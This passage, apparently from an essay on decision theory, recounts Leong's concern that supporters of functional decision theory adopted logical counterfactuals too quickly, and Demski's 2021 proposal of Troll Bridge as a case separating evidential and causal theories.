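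Leong's comment announced the project while it was still under way and raised a related concern. He considered functional decision theory a major advance, but thought its supporters had adopted logical counterfactuals too quickly because the term sounds mathematical. He thought researchers should first ask what people mean by counterfactuals and why they need them to make decisions, because otherwise researchers have no way to choose between rival formalisms.

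Decision theorists can't run an experiment to learn what a rational agent should do, so collaborators like Leong and Demski need problems that both accept as fair tests. In the 2021 exchange, Demski said that evidential and causal theories differ less often than people think, and proposed Troll Bridge as a case where they do differ. But people who accepted every line of the Troll Bridge proof still disagreed about whether refusing to cross was a mistake.
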